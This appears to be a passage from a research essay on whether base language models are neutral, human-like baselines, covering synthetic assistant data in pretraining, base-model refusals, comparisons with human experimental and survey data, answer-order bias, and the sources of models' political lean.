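A small share of the corpus can have a large effect on some prompts. Suppose tuned models wrote 1% of the corpus, and dialogues between a user and an assistant are 200 times as common in their text as in the rest. Tuned models would then have written 67% of these dialogues, a ratio of 200 to 99. Researchers often lay out a prompt as such a dialogue to get a base model to answer a question, so they may be drawing mostly on the part of the corpus most influenced by earlier tuning.

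### Assistant data that developers add

Developers can add far more model-written text to pretraining data than a web crawler picks up by chance. They commonly do this by rephrasing, using an instruction-tuned model to rewrite web pages as explanations, lists or questions and answers. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, call synthetic data a standard component of language model training and note that Nemotron-CC's developers rephrased two trillion tokens.

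In their experiments, pretraining on partly rewritten web text raised benchmark scores. They trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens, half of them original web text and half rewritten by Gemma 3 1B, a small tuned model from Google. Models trained on DCLM, the best existing corpus they tested, had an average score of 13.8. Rewriting pages as tutorials raised this to 14.3, as lists of frequently asked questions to 14.5, and as mathematical word problems to 15.3. A rewriting model 27 times as large did no better, so the method needs fairly little compute.

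Rephrasing changes the distribution that pretraining aims at. If a share w of the corpus consists of rewritten pages, the corpus distribution becomes

p(y) = (1 − w) · p_web(y) + w · Σ p_source(x) · π(y | x)

Here x is a source page, y is a text, the sum runs over all source pages, and π is the tuned model that rewrites them. A base model that matched this corpus perfectly would write like π in a share w of its output. In Niklaus and colleagues' experiments, w was one half. Since π is supposed to keep the facts of each page, rephrasing should affect measures of style and diversity more than measures of knowledge.

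Instruction data brings the base model even closer to an assistant. Alibaba included "high-quality multi-task instruction data" in Qwen2's pretraining to help the model follow instructions. Alibaba also used earlier Qwen models to filter out poor text and write new text. The Allen Institute for AI midtrained Olmo 3 on 100 billion tokens that included instruction examples and reasoning traces, the step-by-step working that reasoning models write before they answer. Both developers released the resulting models as base models.

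NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a similar recipe on a larger scale. NVIDIA pretrained the model on 20 trillion tokens in two phases. Web pages, some filtered and some synthetic, made up about 49% of the first phase and 38% of the second. The corpus also contained text in the style of supervised fine-tuning data, divided into code, science and general subjects.

Some of the data NVIDIA added to Nemotron's pretraining is directly relevant to alignment. NVIDIA took multiple-choice questions about moral scenarios and had a Qwen3 reasoning model, which Alibaba had already tuned, write out the reasoning that leads to an answer. The Nemotron base model's answers to moral dilemmas may therefore partly reflect what Alibaba taught Qwen, so they may not show how a model would answer without any influence from alignment.

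Additions like these can also raise test scores as much as a round of tuning might. NVIDIA generated questions and answers modelled on the training sets of public benchmarks, and added them to 100 billion tokens of continued pretraining. The model's score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, rose from 30.8 to 41.9. Someone who compared the finished base model with its tuned version would attribute none of that gain to tuning, although the added data looked much like tuning data.

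Other developers reuse NVIDIA's data. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes one of the datasets, Nemotron-Pretraining-SFT-v1, as synthetic examples in code, mathematics, general knowledge and basic reasoning, which NVIDIA generated with Qwen3 and DeepSeek models. Anyone who distributes a model trained on it takes on obligations under the Qwen and DeepSeek licences. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) lists the amounts used for another model:

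| Part of the dataset | Tokens (billions) | Passes | Tokens in training (billions) | Share of the mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 190.6 | 5 | 953.0 | 4.1% |
| Code | 58.5 | 6 | 351.0 | 1.5% |
| General | 87.5 | 3 | 262.5 | 1.1% |

Together these come to about 1.57 trillion tokens, or 6.7% of the mix. Tülu 3 was fine-tuned on about a million examples. If those averaged a thousand tokens each, or a billion in total, then this model was trained on over 1,500 times as much fine-tuning-style data before tuning as Tülu 3 was during its fine-tuning stage. The dataset is mostly mathematics and code, so it probably affects how the model solves problems more than it affects the model's opinions.

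In the talk *The Base Model is Dead*, Singh (2026), head of pretraining at Arcee AI, suggests paying less attention to the names of training stages. Singh instead separates next-token learning on supplied text, which includes supervised fine-tuning, from reinforcement learning. Whether a fine-tuning dataset's effect counts as part of the base model or of tuning then depends only on when the developer saves the base checkpoint.

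### A developer that left it out

Microsoft AI took the opposite approach with MAI-Thinking-1, pretraining its base model on 30 trillion tokens with no synthetic text from language models. The developers also tried to remove AI-written text from the sources they collected. Midtraining drew on the same corpus, so it introduced no assistant data either. The company reports that the model had not been trained on any reasoning traces before reinforcement learning began. If the tuned model writes long chains of reasoning, it is much easier to attribute them to tuning than it would be for Olmo 3.

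Some AI-written text probably remains in the data. The web pages run to September 2025 and the books and journals to March 2026, and by then many people were writing with chatbots. A filter with Open Pangram's error rates on English text would reduce a 24% share of AI pages to about 8%. Microsoft AI may have a better filter, but any filter will miss some AI text. The developers also used language models to judge the quality of some documents and to decide which passages to keep from certain sites. These models could only delete text, but their selections affected what remained.

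Leaving out assistant data does not make a base model representative of people. Code, science and mathematics supply about 76% of this model's pretraining tokens and 90% of its midtraining tokens. Its corpus is closer to human-written than NVIDIA's, but programmers and scientists wrote much of it as part of their work. This base model is a cleaner starting point than most for studying what tuning added, but there is no particular reason to prefer it for studying what ordinary people think.

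### Base models that refuse

Some base models refuse harmful requests, although people often assume that only models with alignment training do. The base versions of Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B refused an average of 48% of 100 harmful requests, and the chat versions refused 90%. The base and chat models both refused only 3% of harmless requests, so the base models weren't just refusing everything. These rates count replies that open with stock phrases such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry", so they probably miss some refusals worded differently.

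Alibaba and Google trained the Qwen and Gemma models after ChatGPT's release, and many of these base models' refusals read like a chatbot's. Meta, by contrast, trained LLaMA 1 on web pages from before ChatGPT. The LLaMA 1 base model also refused about half of the harmful requests, but in short, blunt statements, whereas its chat version gave long moral explanations. Comparisons of the models' internals suggested that tuning strengthened a way of refusing that the Qwen and Gemma base models already had, but added something different to LLaMA 1.

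The newer base models could have learned to refuse without text from ChatGPT, because human text also contains many refusals. People on forums say they can't help, often because they don't know the answer, and customer service staff turn requests down every day. The prompts also presented the exchange as one between a user and an assistant, and a model that has learned how people write might well predict that an assistant would decline to help with a crime.

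LLaMA 1's refusal rate is strong support for this alternative. The model refuses about half the time with almost no chatbot text in its corpus, so the 48% average can't be a measure of contamination. The style of the refusals is better evidence of contamination, since it changed between LLaMA 1 and the newer models, and few humans begin a sentence with "As an AI". Even so, three models are too few to settle the cause. LLaMA 1 was a weaker model that sometimes just repeated the request. Qwen 1.5 may have had instruction data in pretraining, as Qwen2 did. Google filtered unsafe text out of Gemma 2's pretraining data, which would have removed examples of people complying with harmful requests and could make refusal more likely without adding any examples of refusal. Experiments that add or remove documents about AI are better suited to separating these causes.

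### What the subtraction leaves out

Whatever the cause, a behaviour that the base model already has drops out of the measured effect of tuning. Let t be the tuned model's refusal rate and b the base model's. Let b₀ be the rate of an imaginary base model with the same training, except that other human text replaces all the assistant data and model-written text. Then

t − b₀ = (b − b₀) + (t − b)

The usual comparison measures only the last term, which for the three models is 90 − 48 = 42 points. If human text alone would have produced a rate of 48%, then b₀ equals b and the comparison misses nothing. If it would have produced only 20%, assistant training has contributed 70 points, 28 of them through pretraining. Nobody has measured b₀ for Qwen 1.5 or Gemma 2. The 42-point figure still correctly measures how much these models' own tuning added, but it is misleading to use it to estimate how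 much of the refusal comes from alignment training in general, or to treat the other 48 points as what humans would do.

The same problem affects comparisons between generations of models, since a developer may move assistant data from tuning into pretraining. This might be one reason Binz and colleagues found such a small gap between Qwen2's base and instruction-tuned models in predicting human behaviour. But the gap was much wider by Qwen3.5, and it seems unlikely that Alibaba had stopped using such data. Assistant data in pretraining can therefore hide part of what alignment training does without making base and tuned models the same.

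The comparison can also go wrong in the other direction, by crediting tuning with an ability that the base model already had but didn't always use. The best-known case is Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model that Alibaba pretrained on a large amount of mathematics, some of it written by earlier tuned models. In 2025, Rulin Shao and colleagues trained it further with reinforcement learning. Rewarding correct answers raised its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, by 29.1 percentage points. Random rewards, which carried no information about which answers were right, still raised it by 21.4 points.

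Random rewards can't teach mathematics, but they can lead the model to do more of what it already tended to do, because the training algorithm limits each update in a way that favours responses that were already probable. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often wrote Python code as part of its reasoning, without running it, and its answers were more accurate when it wrote code. During training with random rewards, the share of solutions with such code rose from about 65% to over 90%. A researcher who saw only the scores before and after the normal run would credit reinforcement learning with 29 points of mathematical ability. The random run suggests that most of the gain came from eliciting what the model had already learned in pretraining.

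Qwen's pretraining data may have included the test problems. Other researchers gave the model the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, and it completed more than half of them word for word. Shao and colleagues also tried random rewards on Llama and OLMo models, which gained little or got worse. Someone who tested a new training method only on Qwen could therefore mistake an effect of Qwen's pretraining for a success of the method.

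## Comparing base and tuned models with human responses

The most direct way to test whether a base model resembles people is to give both the same tasks. Several recent studies have done this with base models and their tuned versions, and most found the base model closer to people on at least some kinds of task.

A base model can match human responses better than a tuned model does and still match them poorly. Suppose 70% of people choose the first of two options. A tuned model that chooses it 99% of the time is off by 29 points, while a base model that chooses it 50% of the time is off by 20. The base model is closer, but choosing at random would be just as close. Comparing a base model with random choice therefore helps in judging whether it is representative.

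### Predicting what participants did

Psych-201, the dataset that Binz and colleagues built from experiments with 208,021 participants, contains about 26 million responses. Each record is a transcript of one participant's whole session. In one experiment, people saw strings such as "seaplane" and "bunkpunk" and pressed one key for a real English word and another for an invented one. The transcript contains the instructions, then each string followed by the key that the participant pressed. The researchers ran these transcripts through each model and recorded the probability it gave to each response, given everything that came before. The score is the average negative log-likelihood:

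NLL = −(1/N) Σ ln P(responseᵢ | instructions and earlier trials)

Lower scores on this measure are better, and overconfidence raises the score. Suppose a participant presses the correct key nine times out of ten. A model that always gives the correct key a probability of 90% scores 0.33. A model that always gives it 99% scores 0.47, although both models assign that key the highest probability on every trial.

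On this measure, base models led instruction-tuned models by an average of 0.11 standard deviations and reasoning models by 0.14. These leads are small, since psychologists usually call even 0.2 small, but they are very consistent. The lead over models trained on images was 0.07. Base models' lead was widest on reasoning and language tasks, and most of its growth across the Qwen generations came between Qwen2.5 (0.04) and Qwen3 (0.13).

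Overconfidence alone doesn't explain why the tuned models predict human responses less well than the base models. Tuning tends to concentrate a model's probability on fewer answers, but that wouldn't by itself make the model's top choice less accurate. Binz and colleagues found that the tuned models were also less accurate in experiments with a fixed set of choices. The prompt format doesn't explain the gap either. The main results use plain text for every model, and the tuned models did even worse with their own chat templates.

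The best model, the base version of Qwen2.5-72B, had an NLL of 1.557, the score a model would get if it gave each response the participants made a probability of about 21%. Even a perfect model would score well above zero, because some tasks have many possible responses and people are partly unpredictable. This makes it harder to tell how well the best model represents the participants, so the dataset is better for ranking models than for deciding whether any of them could replace the participants.

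Adding details about the participant to the prompt, such as age, gender, nationality and education, did little to help the model predict individuals. It changed the scores by at most 0.02 standard deviations, for better or worse, even in developmental experiments, where age is known to matter. Such details may still help a model match the average of a group.

### A tuned model that beats its base

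Tuning can also make a model more like people. Centaur is a Llama model fine-tuned on Psych-101, a smaller predecessor of Psych-201. Binz and colleagues tested it on tasks that weren't in its training data, and it predicted human responses better than its base model did, by 0.28 standard deviations (standard error 0.10). That gain is about twice the size of the average loss from reasoning training. Some of it may come from learning what transcripts of experiments look like, but that would still be a gain over the base model.

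Centaur's improvement shows that its base model was not as human-like as a model of its size could be. Treating the base model as neutral would make that improvement look like a distortion. Whether tuning makes a model more or less human-like depends on what the tuning rewards. Developers usually tune models to give helpful and correct answers, and people in experiments often give answers that are neither.

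Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, found something similar with far less data. Using a survey on COVID-19 misinformation, they compared several ways of simulating a population from a small pilot sample. Fine-tuning on the pilot answers best balanced matching the overall distribution, the relationships between variables and the individual answers, although how well it worked varied between subgroups.

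### Games with and without a history

In most of Psych-201, participants make choices alone. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, looked mainly at choices that people make while dealing with someone else. They compared 120 pairs of base and tuned models on 10,050 human decisions from four families of games:

- In bargaining, two players take turns proposing how to divide a sum that loses value each round.
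- In persuasion, a seller who knows a product's quality, and profits from every sale, advises a buyer over 20 rounds.
- In negotiation, a buyer and a seller with private valuations exchange price offers.
- In repeated matrix games, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players choose between two actions for ten rounds.

At each decision, the researchers rescaled the model's probabilities for the allowed answers, such as "accept" and "reject", to add up to 1. They then calculated the correlation between these probabilities and what people did. The model with the higher correlation won that comparison.

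Base models won 213 comparisons and tuned models won 22. Base models led in all four game families: 75 to 4 in bargaining, 32 to 4 in persuasion, 25 to 1 in negotiation and 81 to 13 in matrix games. These 235 comparisons are about half of the 480 possible with 120 model pairs and four families. Shapira and colleagues dropped a pair if either model put less than 80% of its probability on the allowed answers, or if both had correlations below 0.3. Base models also won under other thresholds.

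But tuned models won when there was no history to draw on, by 57 to 14 on one-shot matrix games and 62 to 28 on choices between two lotteries. They also led in the first round of the longer games, by 61 to 32 in bargaining, but lost from the second round on, by 82 to 4.

Shapira and colleagues explain this by distinguishing normative theories, which describe how people should act, from descriptive ones, which describe how they do act. In a one-shot game, people's choices are fairly close (a correlation of 0.62) to the Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Tuned models were closer to the equilibrium than base models (0.41 compared with 0.28), so they were also closer to people. Over many rounds, people retaliate, return favours and hold grudges, and a model that has learned to prefer approved behaviour predicts this badly.

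Another explanation is that in later rounds the model has the player's earlier decisions in its input, and pretraining makes models very good at continuing patterns in text. This might also explain why tuned models did better on lotteries here, while Binz and colleagues found base models ahead in every domain, including risky choices. Most responses in Psych-201 follow earlier ones from the same person. Neither study separates the two explanations, but scoring only the first response in each Psych-201 session would be a simple test.

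The prompt format explains little of the base models' lead. In the main comparison, base models got plain text and tuned models got their chat template. Base models still won by 5.0 to 1 when both got plain text, and by 5.3 to 1 when both got the chat template, which the base models had not been tuned to use. Base models also won 959 of 1,003 comparisons across ten wordings of the prompt, including wordings that asked the model to predict a human or to play a selfish character.

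But the base models needed a prompt that ended with the start of a structured answer for them to complete, `{"decision": "`. When the researchers replaced this with looser endings, the total probability the models gave to the allowed answers fell from about 90% to below 10%. The base models' advantage therefore depends on a prompt that leads them to give one of the allowed answers.

Correlation also doesn't measure how close a model's predictions are to the actual rates, which matters for representativeness. If people accept three offers 20%, 40% and 60% of the time, a model that predicts 70%, 80% and 90% has a perfect correlation with them. It ranks the offers correctly, but a simulated market built on it would have far too many sales. The people in these games were also playing against language models, usually without knowing it, so they may have behaved differently than they would with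 other people.

### Where people agree and where they don't

SimBench, a benchmark from Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SIMBENCH*, compares whole distributions of answers. It combines 20 datasets of multiple-choice questions, including opinion surveys, moral dilemmas, personality tests and gambles. For each question, the model has to predict what share of a group chose each option. The error is the total variation distance,

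TVD(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

which is the share of probability that would have to move to turn the model's distribution Q into the human distribution P. The benchmark converts this error into a score on which 100 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than giving every option the same probability.

Large tuned models beat their base models on this benchmark, but small ones often lost to them:

| Model | Base | Tuned |
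|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 13.3 | 27.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 1.2 | 16.6 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 15.9 | 18.3 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 5.5 | 18.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.1 | −0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.8 | 6.4 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 2.6 | −21.4 |

OLMo-2-32B scored 15.9, the highest of any ordinary base model. To match the human responses, 28% of its probability would have to move to different options, compared with 35% for an even spread over the options and 19% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the 45 models.

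Hu and colleagues used the probabilities of the answer letters for base models, but asked tuned models to estimate the percentage of the group that would choose each option. They did this because the letter probabilities of tuned models gave much worse scores, often well below zero. A tuned model can therefore score well by predicting public opinion even if its own answers would be nothing like the public's.

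The effect of tuning depended on how divided people were. Hu and colleagues sorted the questions by the entropy of the human answers, scaled so that 1 means an even split. Tuning raised scores by up to 40 points where people mostly agreed. The benefit shrank steadily as disagreement grew and became a loss above an entropy of about 0.8, which for two options is a split of roughly 76 to 24. They suggest that this happens because tuning pushes a model towards one preferred answer, while pretraining rewards covering all the answers people give.

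This is plausible, but a base model that knew nothing would produce much the same pattern. Take a dataset with two yes-or-no questions. People split 50–50 on the first and 90–10 on the second. A model that answers at random gives 50–50 on both, so its error is 0 on the first question and 0.4 on the second. SimBench divides each error by the average error of random answering in the dataset, here 0.2, and subtracts the result from 1:

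| | People | Random answerer | Score | Tuned model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 50–50 | 50–50 | 100 | 80–20 | −50 |
| Question 2 | 90–10 | 50–50 | −100 | 90–10 | 100 |

On the first question, the random answerer seems to match a divided population perfectly. "Tuning" appears to subtract 150 points where people disagree and add 200 where they agree, although the starting model had no information about anybody. Only the second question shows that the answers are random, and the random answerer's average over the two questions is zero.

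Most of the real base models score above zero overall, so they aren't completely random. But many are close enough to zero that some of their apparent skill on divided questions probably comes from spreading their answers evenly. Hu and colleagues estimated that instruction tuning lowers scores by 1.7 points by reducing entropy and raises them by 6.5 points in other ways, such as by improving instruction following. The 6.5 points also include any benefit from asking for percentages, because only the tuned models answered in percentages.

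Centaur did better than its base model here too, scoring 8.5 compared with 1.2, but ordinary instruction tuning raised the same base model to 16.6. Centaur was strongest on questions that divided people, while the instruction-tuned model was strongest on questions where people agreed.

### Answers that follow the letter A

Random answering has been a problem in this research from early on. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) compared nine models' answers to 1,498 opinion questions with those of Americans. The base models came closest to moderates, Protestants, Catholics and people with lower incomes. The paper suggests this might be because the models learned from similar pools of writers on the internet. If so, a model's survey answers would indicate whom its corpus represents.

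Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, found a simpler explanation for models' survey answers in the letters that label the options. They gave 43 models 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's annual American Community Survey, on topics such as sex, health insurance, employment and income, and compared the answers with those of about 3.2 million people. Every model had a substantial bias related to the letter "A", and smaller models tended to choose the same letter almost regardless of the question.

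They then asked each question with its options in many different orders and averaged the answers. If a model always gives the option labelled "A" a probability of 90%, "yes" gets 90% when it comes first and 10% when it comes second, for an average of 50%. After averaging, the base models' answers were nearly uniform on every question, whatever the size of the model. They split about evenly between male and female, as people do, but they also split about evenly on whether the respondent had given birth in the past year, to which most people answer no.

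Tuned models' answers varied more from question to question but were still closer to an even split than to the census. Even GPT-4, which came closest to the human populations, was nearer to the census than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

Random answers most resemble those of whichever group is most evenly divided. If one group splits 55–45 on a question and another 85–15, a random 50–50 split is 5 points from the first and 35 from the second. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found this pattern in the census data, in Santurkar's opinion questions and in two international surveys. The lower-income, moderate, Protestant and Catholic groups that base models seemed to represent had the answers closest to uniform in their categories. People over 65 and widowed people, whom the models seemed to represent badly, had answers among the furthest from uniform.

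Some details in the 2023 results fit this explanation well. Ada, a small and weak base model from OpenAI, scored highest of the nine models across the income and ideology groups. When the researchers prompted models to answer as a member of a particular group, most moved somewhat closer to that group, but ada did not. If a model's answers depend little on the question, a description of the respondent would probably have little effect on them either. Santurkar and colleagues checked that their results held when they shuffled the options, but shuffling can't detect a model that answers at random, because its answers are random in any order.

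The scores were also low by human standards, since each of the 60 demographic groups in the study was closer to the overall American public than any model was. Tuned models matched different groups than base models did, but how much of that shift is political is a separate question.

A base model can give near-uniform answers even if it has learned something about people. Suppose a model would favour "yes" by odds of 3 to 1 if the options had no letters, but labelling an option "A" multiplies its odds by 50. "Yes" then gets a probability of 99.3% when it comes first and 5.7% when it comes second. The average is 52.5%, although the underlying preference is 75%. Shuffling the options cancels the letter bias but also hides most of the preference. The census result shows that researchers can learn very little about a base model from multiple-choice answers in this format, though the model may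 have learned a good deal that other tests can reveal.

The studies of games and experiments are less exposed to this problem. A model that ignores the situation has no correlation with human decisions, so it would rarely have won in Shapira and colleagues' comparisons. On Psych-201, a random answerer could beat an overconfident model on likelihood but not on accuracy, and the base models were ahead on accuracy too.

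### Whether newer models still do this

Most of the models in the census study are now several generations old. More recent tests show that the order of the options still matters for many models, though much less for some of the strongest.

*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) found only small order effects in most of the recent tuned models it tested. Listing an answer first made models about 2 percentage points more likely to choose it. In 83% of cases, a model gave the same answer in all 33 attempts, including 12 with the order reversed. The exception was GPT-5 mini, which moved 16 points towards the first option in one format and 23 points towards the last in a yes-or-no format.

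Smaller open models do worse. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), reversing the answer scale moved the average survey answer by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. All the models in that study were built on a small tuned model from Microsoft, and the paper suggests that its size may be one reason. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found large order effects in all three models it tested, and these changed how closely the models matched human answers. A Mistral model matched people most closely of the three when choosing between separate options and least closely on rating scales, while a Gemma model did the opposite.

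*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that current instruction-tuned and reasoning models can still strongly favour one answer whatever the question. According to *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, the bias remains even when researchers tell a model that the options are in random order or ask it to reason step by step, so they still have to shuffle the options themselves.

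Nearly all of this evidence comes from tuned models. No one seems to have repeated the census test on the base models of 2025 and 2026. The closest substitute is SimBench, which includes four Gemma 3 base models from 2025. Their scores ranged from −16.2 to 7.7, so none was much more accurate than random answering, though this doesn't show that their answers were uniform. Newer base models may well answer multiple-choice questions better, because developers such as NVIDIA now include such questions in pretraining data. If so, the improvement would come partly from data that resembles tuning data, and the better answers wouldn't necessarily be closer to human responses.

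### Continuing real conversations

Free text avoids the problem of answer letters. In *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) gave base and tuned models the start of a real conversation and had them write the next message as one of the people in it. The conversations came from Reddit, from logs of people using chatbots and from two collections of dialogues about tasks such as planning a trip.

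They describe a base model as a mixture of speakers. Let c be the conversation so far, u the next message and z the hidden state of the person writing it, such as their mood, beliefs and goals. Then

p(u | c) = ∫ p(u | c, z) · p(z | c) dz

A base model in effect continues a prompt as the kind of person likely to have written it might. The more of someone's messages the prompt contains, the narrower the range of likely writers becomes. Tuning replaces much of this mixture of possible writers with one consistent assistant.

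Kang and colleagues compared the messages as a group using MAUVE, which converts texts to points in an embedding space and checks whether two collections cover the same regions. Scores run from 0 to 1, where 1 means the collections are indistinguishable by this method. On Reddit and two sets of chatbot logs, base models scored between 0.95 and 0.97, and their tuned versions substantially lower. The tuned models' messages were also less varied.

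In one trip-planning dialogue, the user had a list of preferences, including outdoor seating because of COVID, and the other person opened by asking how they were. The human user said they were fine, and so did the base model. The tuned model said it was fine, explained that it was in town for the day and asked for recommendations with outdoor seating. Tuned models averaged 2.8 to 6.6 preferences per message, compared with 0.9 for people and 0.9 to 1.2 for base models.

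The results didn't all favour base models. In dialogues about booking services, the researchers compared how often people and models made each kind of move, such as giving information or making a request. The tuned version of Qwen2.5-14B matched people better than its base model, and the best match came from having a base model write several candidate messages and a tuned model pick one. The tuned models had explicit instructions to simulate a user, while the base models just continued the text, so some of the differences may come from the prompt.

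A score of 0.97 is far more impressive than anything base models achieved on surveys, and random answers couldn't get near it. But Reddit is close to the best possible case for a base model. Its users write a lot online, developers have used their votes to choose training data, and the models may have seen some of these conversations in pretraining. The people in the chatbot logs are also a self-selected group. Kang and colleagues assume a representative corpus when they argue that a base model approximates human writers, and they acknowledge that real corpora have biases. A harder test would use conversations among people who rarely write online, such as transcripts of speech recorded after the model's training data ends.

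## Whether political lean comes from pretraining or tuning

Chatbots tend to give left-of-centre answers to political questions. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, asked 41 tuned models 46 policy questions from a survey of American voters, and every model fell on the Democratic side. Researchers disagree about where this lean comes from. If it comes from the pretraining data, the base model already has it, and a before-and-after comparison will miss most of it. If tuning adds it, the base model is a reasonable political baseline. Audits of training data, models' survey answers and studies of model internals seem to support different conclusions, partly because they measure different things.

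### What the training data contain

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) carried out the most direct audit, *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* They sampled between 145,000 and 474,000 English documents from each of six datasets, leaving out code and mathematics. Two mid-sized language models then labelled each document left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. The labels follow American party lines, so "estate tax" counts as left-leaning and "death tax" as right-leaning.

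| Dataset | Use | Left | Right | Left-to-right ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Pretraining (Olmo 3) | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Midtraining (Olmo 3) | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Pretraining (Falcon 2) | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pretraining (Pythia) | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Dolci SFT | Supervised fine-tuning (Olmo 3) | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| Dolci DPO | Preference optimisation (Olmo 3) | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

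Left-leaning documents are more common than right-leaning ones in all six datasets. The tuning data contain less political content than the pretraining data, but that content is more one-sided.

The classifier misses a larger share of left-leaning documents than of right-leaning ones. On news articles that people had labelled, it found 59% of the left-leaning ones and 75% of the right-leaning ones. On 145 political documents from Dolma, it found 81% and 89%. Correcting for these misses would raise Dolma 3's left-to-right ratio from 1.77 to between 1.9 and 2.3, so the misses can't explain the lean.

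False alarms are harder to rule out. About 94% of Dolma 3 is neutral, so if the classifier wrongly called 1% of neutral documents left-leaning, that would account for a quarter of the left-leaning total. The classifier labelled 14% of the neutral news articles as left or right. It must do much better on ordinary web pages, since it called only 6% of Dolma 3 political, but the Dolma test set had no neutral documents to check this with.

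As a second check, Ceron and colleagues counted pages from 94 popular American news outlets. In three of the pretraining datasets, 80% to 86% of the matching pages came from left-leaning outlets. This is not strong confirmation, because 74 of the 94 outlets were left-leaning, so equal numbers of pages from each would have given 79%.

Some of the lean in the tuning data may be a by-product of safety training. In the data for Olmo 2, Olmo 3's predecessor, 79% of the pretraining documents that took a side on civil rights and minority protections supported them, compared with 97% of such documents in the fine-tuning data. One common topic among the political documents in Olmo 3's fine-tuning data has "harmful", "stereotypes", "respectful" and "request" among its top words, which sounds like a chatbot refusing a prejudiced request. A developer who wanted only to stop a model from insulting people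 could therefore end up with data that a classifier labels left-leaning.

### What a correlation over eight issues can show

To compare the data with the models, Ceron and colleagues used 239 policy statements from voting-advice websites in seven European countries. They put each statement in six wordings, including a negated one and a reversed one, and collected 2,160 answers per statement from each model. They then grouped the statements into eight issues. For the training data, the stance on an issue was

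stance = (supporting documents − opposing documents) / (supporting + opposing documents)

The average correlation between a model's stances and those of its training data was 0.88. It was 0.92 between Olmo 3's base model and Dolma 3, and 0.96 between the fine-tuned model and its fine-tuning data. Pythia's correlation was 0.66 and not statistically significant, because many of its answers were invalid. According to the paper, these results suggest that the match between data and model is already established in pretraining.

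Eight issues are very few for a correlation, so the 95% confidence interval for Falcon 2 is wide, running from 0.46 to 0.98. Four of the issues are left-wing positions, such as expanding the welfare state, and four are right-wing ones, such as restricting migration. In every dataset, the documents on balance supported the left-wing positions and opposed the right-wing ones. By the published counts, if a model supported all four left-wing positions and opposed all four right-wing ones, all equally strongly, its stances would correlate at 0.91 with RefinedWeb. That is slightly higher than the 0.88 for Falcon 2, which was trained on RefinedWeb. The correlation therefore shows that the models and their data both lean left, but very little beyond that.

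A match between a model's politics and its training data can't show which stage of training was responsible. The four pretraining datasets have an average correlation of 0.96 with one another. In Olmo 2's data, the correlation between the main pretraining corpus and the fine-tuning set is about 0.93, so a model that got its politics entirely from either dataset would match the other almost as well.

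In the same study, Olmo 3's base model leaned the same way as its tuned versions on all eight issues, though less strongly, and its stance was statistically significant on six of them. The negated and reversed wordings make it less likely that the base model was just agreeing with whatever it read. This is fairly good evidence that some of the lean was there before tuning, at least in this model family.

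Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2025), in *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, used more questions, based on 32 US Supreme Court cases. The stances of the eight models they tested matched those in pretraining corpora more closely than they matched public opinion. The researchers found no significant correlation between the models' stances and those in post-training data. Only the two models from the Allen Institute had been trained on the exact corpus in the comparison. For the others, the researchers used the nearest public substitute or had no corpus at all. The study supports a link with pretraining data, but because all eight models had been tuned, it can't show how strong the lean was before tuning.

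### Base models at the political centre

Aldahoul and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion using survey answers. They took the Cooperative Election Study, which asks 60,000 American voters about policy, and used principal component analysis to reduce the answers to a single score. This method finds the weighted sum of answers that varies most among respondents. Negative scores are Democratic and positive scores are Republican. They placed the base and tuned versions of three models on this scale, using each model's most frequent answer over ten runs.

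| Model | Shift towards Democrats, 2022 questions | Shift, 2024 questions | Variance of answers, base | Variance, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 3 | 2.9 | 2.4 | 0.97 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.0 | 1.6 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 3.4 | 3.0 | 1.00 | 0.63 |

Strong Democrats averaged −3.06 on the 2022 questions, and the tuned models scored around −2.75. The base models were near the centre, except that Llama scored −1.73 on the 2022 questions. The paper concludes that tuning introduces or greatly amplifies the partisan lean, and that pretraining is not its main source.

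But a respondent can score in the centre without having balanced views. Suppose a survey has four proposals: raising the minimum wage, restricting gun sales, cutting income tax and adding border patrols. Each conservative answer counts as +1 and each liberal one as −1. A voter who wants a higher minimum wage and more border patrols, but rejects the other two, scores 0. Someone who says yes to everything also scores 0, and someone who tosses a coin for each answer scores 0 on average.

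Aldahoul and colleagues ran half the trials with the options in reverse order to check whether the order determined the answers. The base version of Mistral Nemo always chose the first option, so they dropped it. The three remaining base models gave the same answer in both orders more than 85% of the time, so they weren't choosing at random on each run. But a model that supports every proposal would also pass this test, as would one that reacts consistently to some irrelevant word in the question. Detecting those models requires reversing the proposal itself.

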